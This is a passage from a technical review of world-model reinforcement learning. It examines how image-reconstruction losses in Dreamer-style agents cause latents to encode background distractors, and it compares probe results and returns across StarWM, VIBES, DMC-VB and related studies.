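We can calculate the difference between predictable and unpredictable distractors for the film above. If it consists of 60 clips of 100 frames playing in a loop, and the network can memorise all 6,000 frames, identifying one frame takes ln 6,000 ≈ 8.7 nats. The first Dreamer trained on sequences of 50 steps.

| Over 50 steps | Clips played in order | A random frame at every step |
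|---|---|---|
| Information the model pays for | 8.7 nats, once | 8.7 nats at each step, 435 in total |
| Saving in image loss | 2,250 nats | 2,250 nats |
| Largest β at which storing every frame still beats storing none | about 259 | about 5.2 |

At β = 1, the value used in the first Dreamer, storing the film lowers the total loss whether the film is ordered or shuffled. The KL penalty is far larger for the shuffled film, but still much smaller than the reduction in reconstruction loss from storing it. At β = 20, minimizing the loss would mean dropping the shuffled film but still storing the ordered one.

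Experiments with random frames are consistent with the first part of this. Nguyen and colleagues changed the background at random at every step, so that only the agent's body was predictable. Dreamer's latents still encoded most of the background but lost the body. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) moved a shape to a random position at each step and found that DreamerV3 encoded the position almost perfectly, even though it did not help predict anything later.

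Nguyen and colleagues replaced the decoder with an objective that rewards the encoder for keeping information that past latents and actions can predict. They prove that if an optimal encoder of this kind also predicts the reward exactly, the information it discards cannot improve the policy. Such an encoder may still keep irrelevant information if that information is predictable. Their method worked with random frames, where the theory applies. It also did fairly well with natural videos, which the theory does not explain because videos are largely predictable. They suggest that real videos may contain much unpredictable detail, or that the videos were too hard for their network to predict.

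Simple distractors that move predictably are a harder test of this idea. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) compares Dreamer with two decoder-free alternatives. One of these, Momentum Prediction, learns by predicting its own latents. Momentum Prediction was competitive on plain scenes, but with simple moving distractors it stayed near its starting performance on all three tasks. The paper suggests this is because encoding the distractors' motion is an easy way to make latents predictable, though its experiments did not test this directly.

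Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the order in which background video frames play. Their model, StarWM, uses both kinds of KL, one toward a learned prediction for the part of the scene it carries forward in time, and one toward a fixed Gaussian for the background, which it discards when imagining. By default it chooses what to carry forward without using reward, selecting regions that reveal the agent's actions and content that stays consistent from one frame to the next. In the reacher task, where an arm has to touch a target that stays still throughout an episode, the agent's return was 690 with shuffled video frames and 391 with the same kind of video in order. The ordered video was as consistent over time as the target, and displaced it from the part of the scene the model carried forward. When reward prediction also influenced the choice, the return with ordered video rose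 to 789, because the reward depends on the target and not on the video.

### Too much and too little

Fu and colleagues argue that reconstruction captures too much information, but that dropping the decoder and learning from reward alone captures too little. Their example is a humanoid rewarded for moving forward. The motion of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the right torques may require the pose of the whole body. They also found that combining reconstruction and reward prediction in one weighted loss, as Dreamer does, was not enough with complex backgrounds, so they split the latent in two instead.

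The first half of the argument follows from the loss. The second half holds for the reward at the current step, but weakens when the model must also predict later rewards. For example, two humanoids whose centres of mass are moving identically, one in mid-stride and the other about to topple, earn the same reward now but very different rewards half a second later. A model needs to represent the pose to predict both outcomes for any sequence of torques.

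Freed and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a latent predicts the current reward and the next latent as well as the full history would, then, under mild conditions on the encoder, two histories with the same latent lead to the same rewards under every sequence of actions. The centre of mass alone is not such a latent, because its next movement depends on the pose. So in theory, predicting rewards and latent dynamics is enough to make the latent sufficient. Hafner and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, on the condition that the dataset is large and diverse.

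### When reward prediction is enough

That condition is hard to meet in practice. Hafner and colleagues found in the same paper that reward prediction alone was not enough to train Dreamer on the plain control suite, where reconstruction did best on most tasks. Ma and colleagues got worse and more erratic results from DreamerV2 when they removed the image loss. In DreamerV3, blocking the reconstruction gradients hurt performance more than blocking the reward and value gradients, on 14 varied tasks.

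The results change when distractors are present. Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, took a standard actor-critic agent without a decoder and added two losses, one for predicting the reward and one for predicting the next latent. On six control-suite tasks with video backgrounds, this simple agent performed nearly as well as much more elaborate methods, and sometimes better. Without the reward loss, its latents collapsed, since mapping every image to the same vector makes the next latent trivial to predict. Removing the latent prediction loss reduced performance only slightly.

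One of their results supports the humanoid argument. Performance dropped when they predicted the reward with a single linear layer on the latent. They hypothesise that a linear predictor forces the latent to keep only what the reward needs, such as the centre of mass, and to discard information about the joints. A predictor with a hidden layer can do that filtering itself, so the latent can keep the joint information. They also tried training the dynamics model to match the critic's estimate of long-term return, which in principle reflects the joints, but this worked less well, possibly because those estimates are noisy when distractors are present.

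Freed and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they changed the objective but kept the architecture. On six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, a version trained only to predict rewards and next latents reached an average return of 606, while the version that reconstructed images reached 417. Their latent has a fixed length and fixed noise, which limits how much information it can hold, and they credit this limit with removing the distractors. *RePo* (2023) similarly drops Dreamer's decoder and learns from reward, and it penalizes unpredictable latents, adjusting the penalty's weight during training.

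Reward prediction can still be an unreliable training signal early in training. On a simulated tap-turning task, two of the six runs of Freed and colleagues' reward-and-dynamics version never learned the task. Learning became more reliable with an additional loss that trains the latent to predict its successor as accurately as the full history can.

The conflicting results make sense if reconstruction is useful in proportion to how much of the changing image is relevant to the task. On a plain background, nearly every changing pixel belongs to the body, so the decoder provides thousands of useful training signals per step, many more than reward prediction does. When a film plays in the background, most of those signals concern the film. This explanation is an inference from experiments that also differ in algorithm and architecture. The control-suite tasks where reward prediction did well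 also mostly provide rewards at nearly every step. When rewards are rare, the model has little evidence about which parts of the image matter, and Hafner and colleagues expected learning from images to help most in that case.

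## What do the learned latents contain when distractors are present?

A low return is only indirect evidence about a latent, because a policy can fail for other reasons. A more direct method is to freeze the trained encoder and train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a known property of the scene from the latent. If the probe beats chance on new images, the latent contains some information about that property. Zhang and colleagues probed the world model DreamerV3 this way in September 2026, in an environment they designed for the purpose. Ortiz and colleagues did something similar in 2024 with a plain autoencoder on simulated robots, and also measured how well policies performed using each latent.

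### A shape in a random place on a random picture

NoisyShape, the environment of Zhang and colleagues, shows a single geometric object on a 64 × 64 image. The agent has four actions. Two of them move the object's colour forwards or backwards through red, green, blue and black. The other two change size and shape together. The object grows from small to medium to large, then becomes a small version of the next shape in a cycle of circle, triangle, square and pentagon. The current colour, shape and size, together with the actions, determine their future values.

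At every step, the environment also picks a random position for the object and a random background from 6,208 video frames. Neither helps predict anything later. The object covers between 1% and 21% of the image, so most pixels are background.

The rewards in NoisyShape are random, so nothing in it is strictly task-relevant. Colour, shape and size stand in for task-relevant factors because the agent controls them. The random rewards also mean that reward prediction does not help DreamerV3, so the test shows what reconstruction and dynamics prediction keep by themselves.

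Zhang and colleagues ran random actions through each frozen model and trained probes with two hidden layers on its full state of 1,536 numbers. They probed the state just after the model encoded an image, and again after it imagined 15 further steps from the actions alone. The imagined states matter because Dreamer's policy learns from them.

| Model | When probed | Colour | Shape | Size | Position error |
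|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Encoding | 99.9% | 69.4% | 98.9% | 0.006 |
| DreamerV3 | 15 imagined steps | 99.7% | 29.0% | 87.5% | – |
| R2-Dreamer | Encoding | 99.4% | 37.9% | 74.5% | 0.028 |
| R2-Dreamer | 15 imagined steps | 71.4% | 25.4% | 33.3% | – |
| StarWM | Encoding | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.066 |
| StarWM | 15 imagined steps | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | – |
| Chance | | 25% | 25% | 33.3% | 0.071 |

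The position error is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions, in image widths. Always guessing the centre gives 0.071. The probe on DreamerV3's state reached 0.006, a typical error of about five pixels, so the state held most of the information about the position, which is pure noise. But the probe got the shape wrong in three out of ten images, and after 15 imagined steps it did little better than guessing.

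Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the pixel loss, which favours whatever covers most of the frame. Colour and position probably survived when shape did not because errors in them change more pixels. If the decoder draws the object in the wrong place, the pixels are wrong both where the object should be and where it was drawn. If it draws the object in the wrong colour, every pixel of the object is wrong. But drawing a small circle in place of a small pentagon changes only about 30 of the 4,096 pixels.

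Removing the decoder did not solve the problem. R2-Dreamer, a decoder-free relative of DreamerV3, encoded less about position but also much less about shape and size. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training objective, which gets little signal from random backgrounds. They report that Iso-Dream++, which separates the latent into controllable and uncontrollable parts, also failed to filter out the irrelevant content. They could not include DenoisedMDP, a fourth baseline, because it needs rewards.

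Their own model, StarWM, keeps the decoder but uses attention to select which image regions enter the state it carries forward. Discarding noise does not by itself protect the other information. In a partial version that added only a separate background stream to DreamerV3, position almost vanished from the state (an error of 0.068), but shape accuracy at encoding fell to 40%.

### Adding the nuisance factors one at a time

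Zhang and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 on easier versions of the environment, starting with one that had no distraction at all.

| Position | Background | Shape, encoding | Shape, 15 imagined steps | Size, 15 imagined steps | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | White | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Random | White | 99.9% | 67.6% | 92.5% | 0.002 |
| Random | Random video frames | 69.4% | 29.0% | 87.5% | 0.006 |
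| Random | Video played in order | 78.0% | 27.0% | 81.3% | 0.005 |

With no nuisance factors, DreamerV3 kept all the information, so the network can represent the shape and imagine its changes. Random position alone, which adds no pixels to the scene, did not harm encoding but reduced shape accuracy in imagination by a third, so the model lost the shape while predicting forwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to contamination, in which unpredictable detail makes the state hard to predict and the useful signal degrades along with it. Video backgrounds damaged both encoding and imagination.

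The comparison changes the scene but keeps the model and the probes the same, so it is good evidence that the nuisance factors caused the loss. Reading position from the latent with a probe would not be enough to show this. The exact magnitudes of the effects are less certain because each figure averages three training runs, and some runs differed widely (the standard deviation for size was 14 points with random video frames). StarWM's shape accuracy after 15 imagined steps stayed above 99.5% in all three versions with random positions.

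Another version tested whether the latent encoded the background. It used only 20 video frames, drawn at random at each step, while the object moved in straight lines and bounced off the edges. A probe on DreamerV3's state identified the current frame 82% of the time, against 5% by chance, although all 20 frames came from the same clip and would have looked alike. Twenty frames are few enough to memorise, so this result may not carry over to richer footage. A probe on StarWM's state did no better than chance. StarWM did encode the object's position, which was predictable in this version, with an error of 0.0008 against 0.135 for guessing, so its high error in the main test was not due to an inability to represent location.

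Shape was hardest to recover for small and faint objects. With two objects on screen, a probe on DreamerV3's state identified the smaller one's shape 40% of the time at encoding and at chance level in imagination, though it located both objects precisely. When Zhang and colleagues gave the object a texture taken from the background videos and made it half transparent, StarWM lost the shape too (35% at encoding, 25% after 15 steps), because attention can't select a barely visible outline.

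### Does a task signal push the distractor out?

A useful reward might have changed these results. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a DreamerV3-style model on images that combine a few slowly changing hidden numbers, which the task needs, with a high-variance distractor. The model also had to predict the hidden numbers from z_t, the latent sampled for the current image. As Vakalis raised the weight on this prediction, the share of the hidden numbers' variance that a probe could recover from z_t rose from 0.55 to 0.88, about the level available in the image. The task signal added task information but left the distractor readable, as the argument about Dreamer's reward term predicts.

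The result depended on where the task signal entered. When the model could also make its prediction from h_t, the recurrent summary of the past, z_t did not contain the hidden numbers.

A single reward-like target helped much less. When Vakalis trained a model to predict a fixed mixture of four hidden numbers, a probe recovered only 10% of their variance, compared with 77% when all four were targets. Raising the weight on a single target did not make the latent hold more of the hidden numbers. This setting is linear by design, but a real reward that depends nonlinearly on the state may constrain several directions at once.

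### DMC-VB: rebuilding the image and recovering the state

The earlier study by Ortiz and colleagues, published in September 2024, used recorded data instead of trial and error. They trained agents on the true state of a simulated walker, cheetah or humanoid, then recorded agents at several skill levels, with a million steps per dataset. The datasets come in three settings. *None* is the standard scene, while *static* and *dynamic* add the colour, background and camera distractors of the Distracting Control Suite. The background and camera stay still in *static* and move in *dynamic*.

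The encoder compressed three stacked frames into 64 numbers, and a policy network turned these into actions. Ortiz and colleagues trained the policy by behaviour cloning, which teaches it to output the recorded agent's actions. In one version, the cloning loss also trained the encoder. In the others, they trained the encoder first and froze it before training the policy. The pretraining methods included a plain autoencoder; inverse dynamics, which predicts the action taken between two successive observations; and latent forward prediction, which predicts the next latent. They also tried a ready-made DINO encoder.

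To test what the latents contained, two more networks were trained on each frozen encoder, one to reconstruct the images and one to predict the true state. With distractors present, the autoencoder had the lowest image error but a high state error. End-to-end cloning and inverse dynamics had the highest image errors and the lowest state errors, and the images reconstructed from their latents lacked the background objects and the body colour.

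Background, colour and viewpoint dominate the image error that the autoencoder was trained to minimise. In the state error, by contrast, the speed of one joint counts as much as the height of the whole body, because Ortiz and colleagues rescaled each state variable to the same spread. Joint speeds show up only as small differences between stacked frames, and even an encoder trained directly on the true state had most trouble with velocities. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct an image well from a latent that contains little information about how the legs are moving.

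The table gives the average return of policies cloned from expert recordings, over 30 episodes with unseen distractors. The "true state" policies receive no images, so the distractors cannot affect them.

| Task | Distractors | True state | End-to-end cloning | Inverse dynamics | Autoencoder | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | none | 960 | 948 | 947 | 932 | 594 |
| | static | 960 | 932 | 924 | 529 | 75 |
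| | dynamic | 960 | 913 | 883 | 294 | 33 |
| Cheetah, run | none | 890 | 861 | 824 | 543 | 254 |
| | static | 890 | 493 | 447 | 194 | 3 |
| | dynamic | 890 | 329 | 250 | 228 | 120 |
| Humanoid, walk | none | 780 | 587 | 428 | 57 | 36 |
| | static | 780 | 103 | 74 | 14 | 8 |
| | dynamic | 780 | 82 | 61 | 13 | 9 |

On the walker, the autoencoder was nearly as good as the true state without distractors, but lost more than two-thirds of its return with dynamic ones. End-to-end cloning lost only 35 points. The autoencoder also did badly on the humanoid with a plain background, so distractors were not its only problem. DINO's scores may understate how useful its features are, because Ortiz and colleagues had to pad the 64 × 64 frames to DINO's 224 × 224 input size. Latent forward prediction was worse still, scoring 59 on the plain walker.

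No image-based method was robust on the harder bodies, and the encoder may not be the only cause. With recordings from a half-trained cheetah, end-to-end cloning scored 460 without distractors and 417 in the dynamic setting, a far smaller drop than with expert recordings. Ortiz and colleagues expect that recordings of weaker agents cover more situations, so a small mistake is less likely to lead the policy into an unfamiliar one.

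Pretraining the encoder on the true state did not solve the problem either. It matched end-to-end cloning on the walker and cheetah, but on the plain humanoid it scored 116 against 587 for end-to-end cloning. Apparently, the average state error can be low even when there are errors in the few state variables that matter most for keeping a humanoid upright.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Probes can read information that a model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One network was trained only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help it make the judgement. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information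 came from pretrained word vectors, but in artificial tasks the networks also encoded properties that were random noise with respect to the task.

Position can be read from DreamerV3's state, but that does not prove a policy would respond to it, and NoisyShape has no policy to test. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses the term "planning gap" for cases where a probe can decode a task's hidden state from an agent's network but the agent still earns little reward.

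Testing whether a model uses the information it encodes requires an intervention. Allchin edits the network's activations along the direction that encodes the state, checks whether the agent's action changes as it should under the task's rules, and compares the result with that of a random edit of equal size. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) combines probes with interventions on two other world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, playing Breakout and Pong, and reports that the models use the game state that the probes recover. Neither DMC-VB nor the NoisyShape probes include such a test.

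*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a failed probe does not prove information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it. Vakalis gives an example in which a model could infer a hidden parameter from single frames or from how the scene responded to actions over time. Linear probes did not detect the information from responses, but it improved the model's predictions slightly, by about 0.015 nats per token. StarWM's chance-level position score is stronger evidence that the information is missing, because the same kind of probe succeeded when position was predictable.

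*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that more powerful, nonlinear probes can score well by memorising their training examples. It describes a control that randomises the labels to measure how much a probe can memorise, and comparisons with untrained networks, whose random features often contain a surprising amount of information. Zhang and colleagues compare their probes with chance, which is easier to beat. In the simulation by Potapov and colleagues, an untrained random projection preserved more of the signal than the trained VAE did, so including an untrained baseline can change a conclusion.

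Probe scores matter to an agent's designer only if they correlate with returns. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises earlier studies that probed for object locations and game scores without showing this correlation. DMC-VB reports both probe scores and returns, and the encoders with low state error generally supported better policies. But it compares only a few encoders, and the best of them learned from the same recorded actions that the policy had to reproduce.

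## How much does reconstruction cost an agent when the scene varies?

Nuisance detail in a latent matters in practice only if it lowers the agent's return. It rarely does on plain scenes, where adding a decoder can raise the return many times over. With distractors, the agent may lose no measurable return or most of it, and results can vary this widely between tasks in the same benchmark.

### Plain scenes

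On the walking task, learning from pixels gave an average return of 33, compared with 974 for learning from the true state. This was the largest gap among the six tasks that Yarats and colleagues reported. The table gives average returns on all six after 1,000 to 3,000 training episodes, depending on the task.

| Task | Pixels, no decoder | PlaNet | SLAC | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 33 | 949 | 864 | 974 |
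| Reacher | 121 | 949 | – | 953 |
| Cheetah, run | 366 | 701 | 830 | 836 |
| Ball in cup | 593 | 861 | 932 | 981 |
| Finger, spin | 645 | 659 | 900 | 945 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 758 | 802 | – | 860 |

The first and last columns both show soft actor-critic, but with different inputs. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, and SLAC also learn from pixels, but each trains a model of how the latent changes over time, partly by reconstructing sequences of images. SLAC scored within 110 points of soft actor-critic trained on the true state on all four tasks where SLAC has a score.

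PlaNet and SLAC differ from soft actor-critic in much more than the decoder. Yarats and colleagues' SAC+AE is a cleaner test because it just adds a plain autoencoder to soft actor-critic. Its encoder learns from the reconstruction error and from the critic, the network that estimates future reward, and the agent does not learn to predict future states. SAC+AE matched PlaNet and SLAC, so on the walker the decoder recovered most of the missing 941 points.

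Yarats and colleagues also took the encoder of an agent that had learned to walk and used it to initialize new agents that had to stand or run, this time without a decoder. The new agents learned much better than agents trained from scratch.

Reconstruction also did no visible harm on plain scenes in later studies. Two world models from 2026, StarWM (Zhang and colleagues) and the one in *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber), reconstruct only the parts of the image that a learned attention mask selects. Both performed about as well as DreamerV3 on the plain control suite and better than DreamerV3 with distractors. If reconstructing the whole image lowered returns on plain scenes, restricting the reconstruction should have raised them there too.

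Islam and Huber argue that the standard benchmarks don't show how much reconstruction hurts an agent when the scene varies, because their backgrounds are static and the objects that matter fill much of the frame. A good return on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well in a cluttered room.

### Tests with distractors from 2019 to 2022

Yarats and colleagues also replaced the plain background with coloured balls that bounced off each other and the edges of the frame, to imitate unrelated objects moving around a robotics lab. PlaNet and SLAC did drastically worse than SAC+AE, which was largely unaffected. Yarats and colleagues attribute the difference to PlaNet and SLAC's reliance on forward prediction, which is difficult when observations are noisy. SAC+AE may well encode the balls, but its training doesn't require it to predict where they will go. The balls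 left most of the frame empty, so this was a mild test of reconstruction.

In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained the same agent's encoder with three different losses: reconstruction, contrastive and bisimulation. The contrastive loss trains the encoder to distinguish the true next observation from other observations. The bisimulation loss places two situations close together in the latent space if they lead to similar rewards now and later. They tested each version on plain backgrounds, drifting coloured circles and natural video, and included SLAC for comparison.

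SLAC generally performed best on plain backgrounds. With circles in the background, the bisimulation agent maintained its returns while those of the other agents began to fall. With natural video, its returns were much higher than theirs.

The next experiment used a simulated motorway with photorealistic images, 20 other vehicles and a 300-degree view. The agent was rewarded for progress along the road and penalised for collisions and steering. The reconstructing version did poorly, while soft actor-critic with no extra loss did surprisingly well, averaging 123 metres. The bisimulation agent averaged 179 metres. The agent therefore did better without a decoder in this environment, the reverse of the result on the plain walker.

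Later work supports the finding that natural video hurts reconstruction, but not this study's proposed remedy. Tomar and colleagues found that the bisimulation agent did better without its distance loss. In the 2026 tests described below, the same agent had the lowest average return of all the methods compared.

Tomar and colleagues tested agents with videos of cars as backgrounds. Dreamer did well without the videos, but with them it failed on some tasks and did worse on most than a simple agent that predicted only the reward and the next latent state. Adding full-image reconstruction to the simple agent also lowered its returns. When the decoder instead reconstructed the robot on a solid black background, the agent did better than with full reconstruction, but it still failed on the reacher task.

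This is good evidence that the harm comes from what the decoder has to reconstruct, not from having a decoder. But the black-background version requires knowing which pixels belong to the robot. A simulator can provide this information, but Tomar and colleagues consider finding the relevant pixels without such help an open problem.

The studies so far trained the encoder and policy together, or nearly so. Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, pretrained encoders on recordings of several earlier tasks, froze them, and trained a new policy on an unseen task. They used four environments with a lot of visual clutter:

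- the walker with natural video behind it, where the recordings showed standing and walking in both directions and the new task was running;
- a shooting game based on Doom, with varied wall textures and enemies;
- a robot arm with natural video behind it, with 15 tasks in the recordings and 6 new ones;
- a driving simulator with weather, trees and buildings.

Policies learned slowly on top of every encoder trained by reconstruction, and slowest when the encoder was trained to predict future images. Adding reward prediction to the future-image objective helped, but learning remained slow. Encoders trained on the rewards or demonstrations in the recordings led to up to twice the learning efficiency. A contrastive encoder fell in between and did best in the Doom game, which had fewer distractors.

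In the walker environment, a probe on the latent of a β-VAE identified the background video with perfect accuracy. Probes on the encoders that had learned from task information were much less accurate at identifying the video, but they recovered the walker's joint states more accurately than a probe on the β-VAE did. Those encoders had access to information about earlier tasks that the β-VAE never received, so the comparison is not entirely even, and it uses only three training runs per method.

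All of these results predate 2025, and newer agents have since outperformed the ones tested. The results show that reconstruction can hurt an agent's performance when the scene varies, but not how much of the harm came from the reconstruction loss and how much from the particular agents.

### The same agent with three different losses

Freed and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with the loss comparison described earlier, which keeps the architecture fixed. They compared the reward-and-dynamics version ("no history comparison" in the table), the reconstructing version, and their full method, VIBES, which adds the comparison with a prediction made from the full history. They also ran a version of DreamerV3 with about 12 million parameters.

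The experiments used the six tasks of the Distracting Control Suite at the easy difficulty setting, with background, colour and camera distractors all changing throughout each episode. Training used four background videos and testing used four others. The table gives the average return of five training runs after 500,000 environment steps.

| Task | VIBES | No history comparison | Reconstruction | DreamerV3 |
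|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 844 | 593 | 144 | 103 |
| Reacher | 930 | 925 | 360 | 332 |
| Finger, spin | 670 | 469 | 347 | 33 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 696 | 658 | 543 | 339 |
| Cheetah, run | 489 | 436 | 469 | 309 |
| Walker, walk | 574 | 556 | 639 | 547 |
| Mean | 701 | 606 | 417 | 277 |

VIBES beats DreamerV3 by 424 points on average. The gap shrinks to 284 points when the reconstruction loss runs on the VIBES architecture, and this is the best available estimate of how much the loss lowers the score under these conditions. Freed and colleagues suggest that the other 140 points may come from design differences, such as a latent with fixed noise and an encoder with its own memory.

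The average combines very different results across tasks. Reconstruction lowered the score by 700 points on ball in cup and 570 on the reacher, but the results for the cheetah were nearly equal (469 against 489). On the walker, reconstruction had the higher mean, 639 against 574. Five runs are too few to be sure of either difference (p = 0.16 for the cheetah and 0.31 for the walker). Freed and colleagues consider it an open question when reconstruction remains competitive.

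On the reacher, the reconstructing version's returns also varied a great deal between runs. Its mean return was 360, with a 95% confidence interval of ±280, compared with 930 ± 12 for VIBES. Reconstruction can therefore make an agent's returns less reliable as well as lower.

The experiment compares losses when distractors are present. It does not show how much the distractors lowered each agent's performance, because Freed and colleagues did not run these agents on the plain suite. For a rough sense of scale, PlaNet scored 659 on finger spin without distractors and DreamerV3 scored 33 with them. The algorithms and amounts of training differ, but those factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

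Removing the decoder does not guarantee a better return. In these tests, the bisimulation agent from 2020 averaged 68 and CURL, a contrastive method, averaged 391, both below the reconstructing version's 417. Freed and colleagues attribute the 2020 agent's low score to a shortcut in how it computes distances. The tests were also harder than the original ones, which varied only the background and not the camera or the body's colour.

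Freed and colleagues also found that reconstruction hurt learning in a task without images. A simulated snake-like swimming robot with 100 links had to bring its nose to a target. The agent received 401 numbers, including 99 joint angles and 300 body velocities, and controlled the robot through four numbers that set the shape of a travelling wave. VIBES learned faster and reached higher returns than both reconstructing agents. The agent with the VIBES architecture and a reconstruction loss made little progress, and DreamerV3 improved only late in training, with large differences between its four runs.

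The joint angles and velocities affect how the robot moves next, so they are not nuisance factors. But a coarse summary of them may be enough to steer a wave with four settings, while a reconstruction loss penalizes errors in every number. If this explanation is right, reconstruction can be wasteful even when every part of the observation is relevant.

### Does a larger model remove the cost?

The main reply to these results is that a model with enough capacity can encode both the nuisance and the task, as the two-unit autoencoder did in the 64 × 64 example. On this view, reconstruction requires more parameters and computation but does not reduce return if the model is large enough.

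Freed and colleagues have evidence for this from Realistic ManiSkill, a set of robot-arm tasks with photographs of real indoor scenes behind the robot. The environment picks one of 88 scenes at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The arm lifts a cube in one task and turns a tap in the other. The table gives average returns over six training runs.

| Model | Learned parameters | Lift cube | Turn tap |
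|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 |
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 |

Giving DreamerV3 15 times as many parameters raised its return by 40% on the cube and about eightfold on the tap. The larger model had a higher mean return than VIBES on both tasks, though neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.25 and 0.11). Reconstruction therefore did not measurably lower return here, but the model that used it was three times the size of VIBES. The gap in size is even wider after training, because VIBES no longer needs the 1.9 million parameters of the network that compares histories.

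The larger DreamerV3 still encoded the background. Freed and colleagues encoded 50 episodes, or 5,000 frames, with each trained model. For each frame, they found the five frames from other episodes with the closest latents and measured how often these showed the same background scene. With 88 scenes, an encoder that ignored the background would score about 1.1%. DreamerV3 scored 40.9% on the cube task and 41.0% on the tap task, while VIBES scored 8.0% and 5.6%.

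When DreamerV3's nearest neighbours shared a scene, the gripper and cube were sometimes in quite different positions. The neighbours of a VIBES latent usually came from different scenes but showed a similar arrangement of gripper and cube. On the reacher task, VIBES also grouped situations that differ only by a rotation of the arm and target around the centre, for which the best actions are the same. VIBES still encoded some of the background, since its scores were five to seven times chance.

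This test measures which differences between frames dominate the distances between latents. The latent can still contain information about the cube, and the larger DreamerV3's returns show that it does. A policy network can learn to use the parts of the latent that describe the cube and ignore the rest, even if the scene accounts for most of the distance between two latents. The nearest-neighbour scores are therefore compatible with the returns, and together they are the clearest example so far of a latent that contains plenty of nuisance detail and still supports a good policy.

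These results do not establish that capacity solves the problem in general. DreamerV3 had about 203,000 interactions with the environment, compared with 100,000 for VIBES, because Freed and colleagues matched the number of training updates, not the amount of experience. They also did not run the two sizes of DreamerV3 with a plain background. The small model may have failed on the tap for reasons unrelated to the scenes, so we cannot attribute all of the improvement with size to a smaller effect of the background. The benchmark did not include the VIBES architecture with a reconstruction loss, so the comparison with VIBES mixes the effects of loss and architecture.

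DreamerV3 had enough capacity to handle 88 still photographs, but a model of the same size could not handle the moving video, moving camera and changing colours of the Distracting Control Suite. It averaged 277 there, against 701 for VIBES, which has far fewer parameters. Larger models also did not make up for a video background in the 2021 experiments by Fu and colleagues.

The loss function may explain why still photographs are easier. Identifying one of 88 scenes takes ln 88 ≈ 4.5 nats, which the KL term penalizes only once per episode, as it does for clips played in order. After that, the decoder mainly needs enough parameters to store 88 pictures. A moving camera and a changing body colour add new information throughout the episode, which the model must encode however many pictures the decoder stores.

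Keeping the background also has a benefit that return on a single task does not measure. Freed and colleagues point out that VIBES discards whatever does not influence its reward, so it must learn a new latent when the reward changes. They contrast this with DreamerV4, a much larger world model that learns from unlabelled video before it has a task. A reconstructing model's extra parameters may be worthwhile if many different tasks will share the model.

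An encoder specialised for one task becomes less useful as the next task differs more from it. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder with their bisimulation loss on walking, froze it, and found that it also worked for standing and running, because these depend on the same features of the body. They expect that such an encoder would fail at picking up objects, because objects don't affect the reward for walking.

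### What the cost depends on

The size of the object that matters appears to be the most important factor within the Distracting Control Suite. A reconstructing version of VIBES earned at least as much reward as VIBES itself on the walker and 96% as much on the cheetah, whose bodies take up a good part of the image. It earned 39% as much on the reacher, where the agent has to find a small target, and 17% as much on ball in cup, where it has to follow a small ball. This ordering fits the argument that squared error favours whatever contributes the most pixel variance.

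Freed and colleagues offer a different explanation for the reacher, suggesting that many methods neglect the target because they concentrate on what the agent's actions influence, and the actions never move the target. This may be right for methods that look for controllable features, but a pixel loss does not give those features extra weight. For a decoder, the target's small size is the more likely reason.

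Six tasks are too few to settle this, and reacher and ball in cup both have sparse rewards, which could also explain their results. Tomar and colleagues' experiments on ball in cup help to separate the two explanations. With a film in the background and the same sparse reward, an agent that reconstructed only the relevant part of the scene performed well. So the decoder could make up for the sparse reward as long as it did not also have to reconstruct the film.

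Small objects can be difficult for other reasons too. StarWM, which reconstructs selected regions, scored only 98 on ball in cup with shuffled video frames and 114 with ordered video. Its scores were low because its default training signals don't capture objects that move only passively, like the ball. Adding reward prediction raised the scores to 303 and 304, still far below the 844 that VIBES reached under different distractors.

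Reconstruction should also hurt an agent more when the distracting area is larger, but the evidence is indirect. SAC+AE still worked with a few bouncing balls in the scene, whereas adding reconstruction to the simple agent of Tomar and colleagues hurt when a film filled the background. These experiments used different agents as well as different distracting areas.

Tomar and colleagues tested agents without a decoder on the cheetah and walker with the camera zoomed out, which makes the robot smaller and the background larger. The normalised score fell from 0.34 to 0.23 for an agent trained on randomly cropped images, and from 0.27 to 0.23 for one trained on flipped images. Since these agents also did worse, a reconstructing agent's poor return in such a scene is not all due to its reconstruction loss.

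Cropping did well at the normal zoom because the robot is always in the middle of the frame, so the crop removes only background. A method can therefore seem robust to distractors because of how the benchmark places the camera.

The best alternative to reconstruction depends on how the distractor moves. In the StarWM experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested agents on six control-suite tasks with a distractor video, played either in order or with its frames shuffled. Default StarWM, which does not predict reward, was best on five of the six tasks with shuffled frames. R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, led on most tasks with ordered video. Agents that reconstruct the full image fell well behind the best methods in both cases. Only StarWM, with or without reward prediction, had high returns for both kinds of video.

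A benchmark that uses only one kind of video can therefore produce a misleading ranking. Shuffled frames give an advantage to methods that look for consistency over time, and ordered video removes it. Real backgrounds mostly change smoothly, so results with ordered video probably better indicate how methods will handle them.

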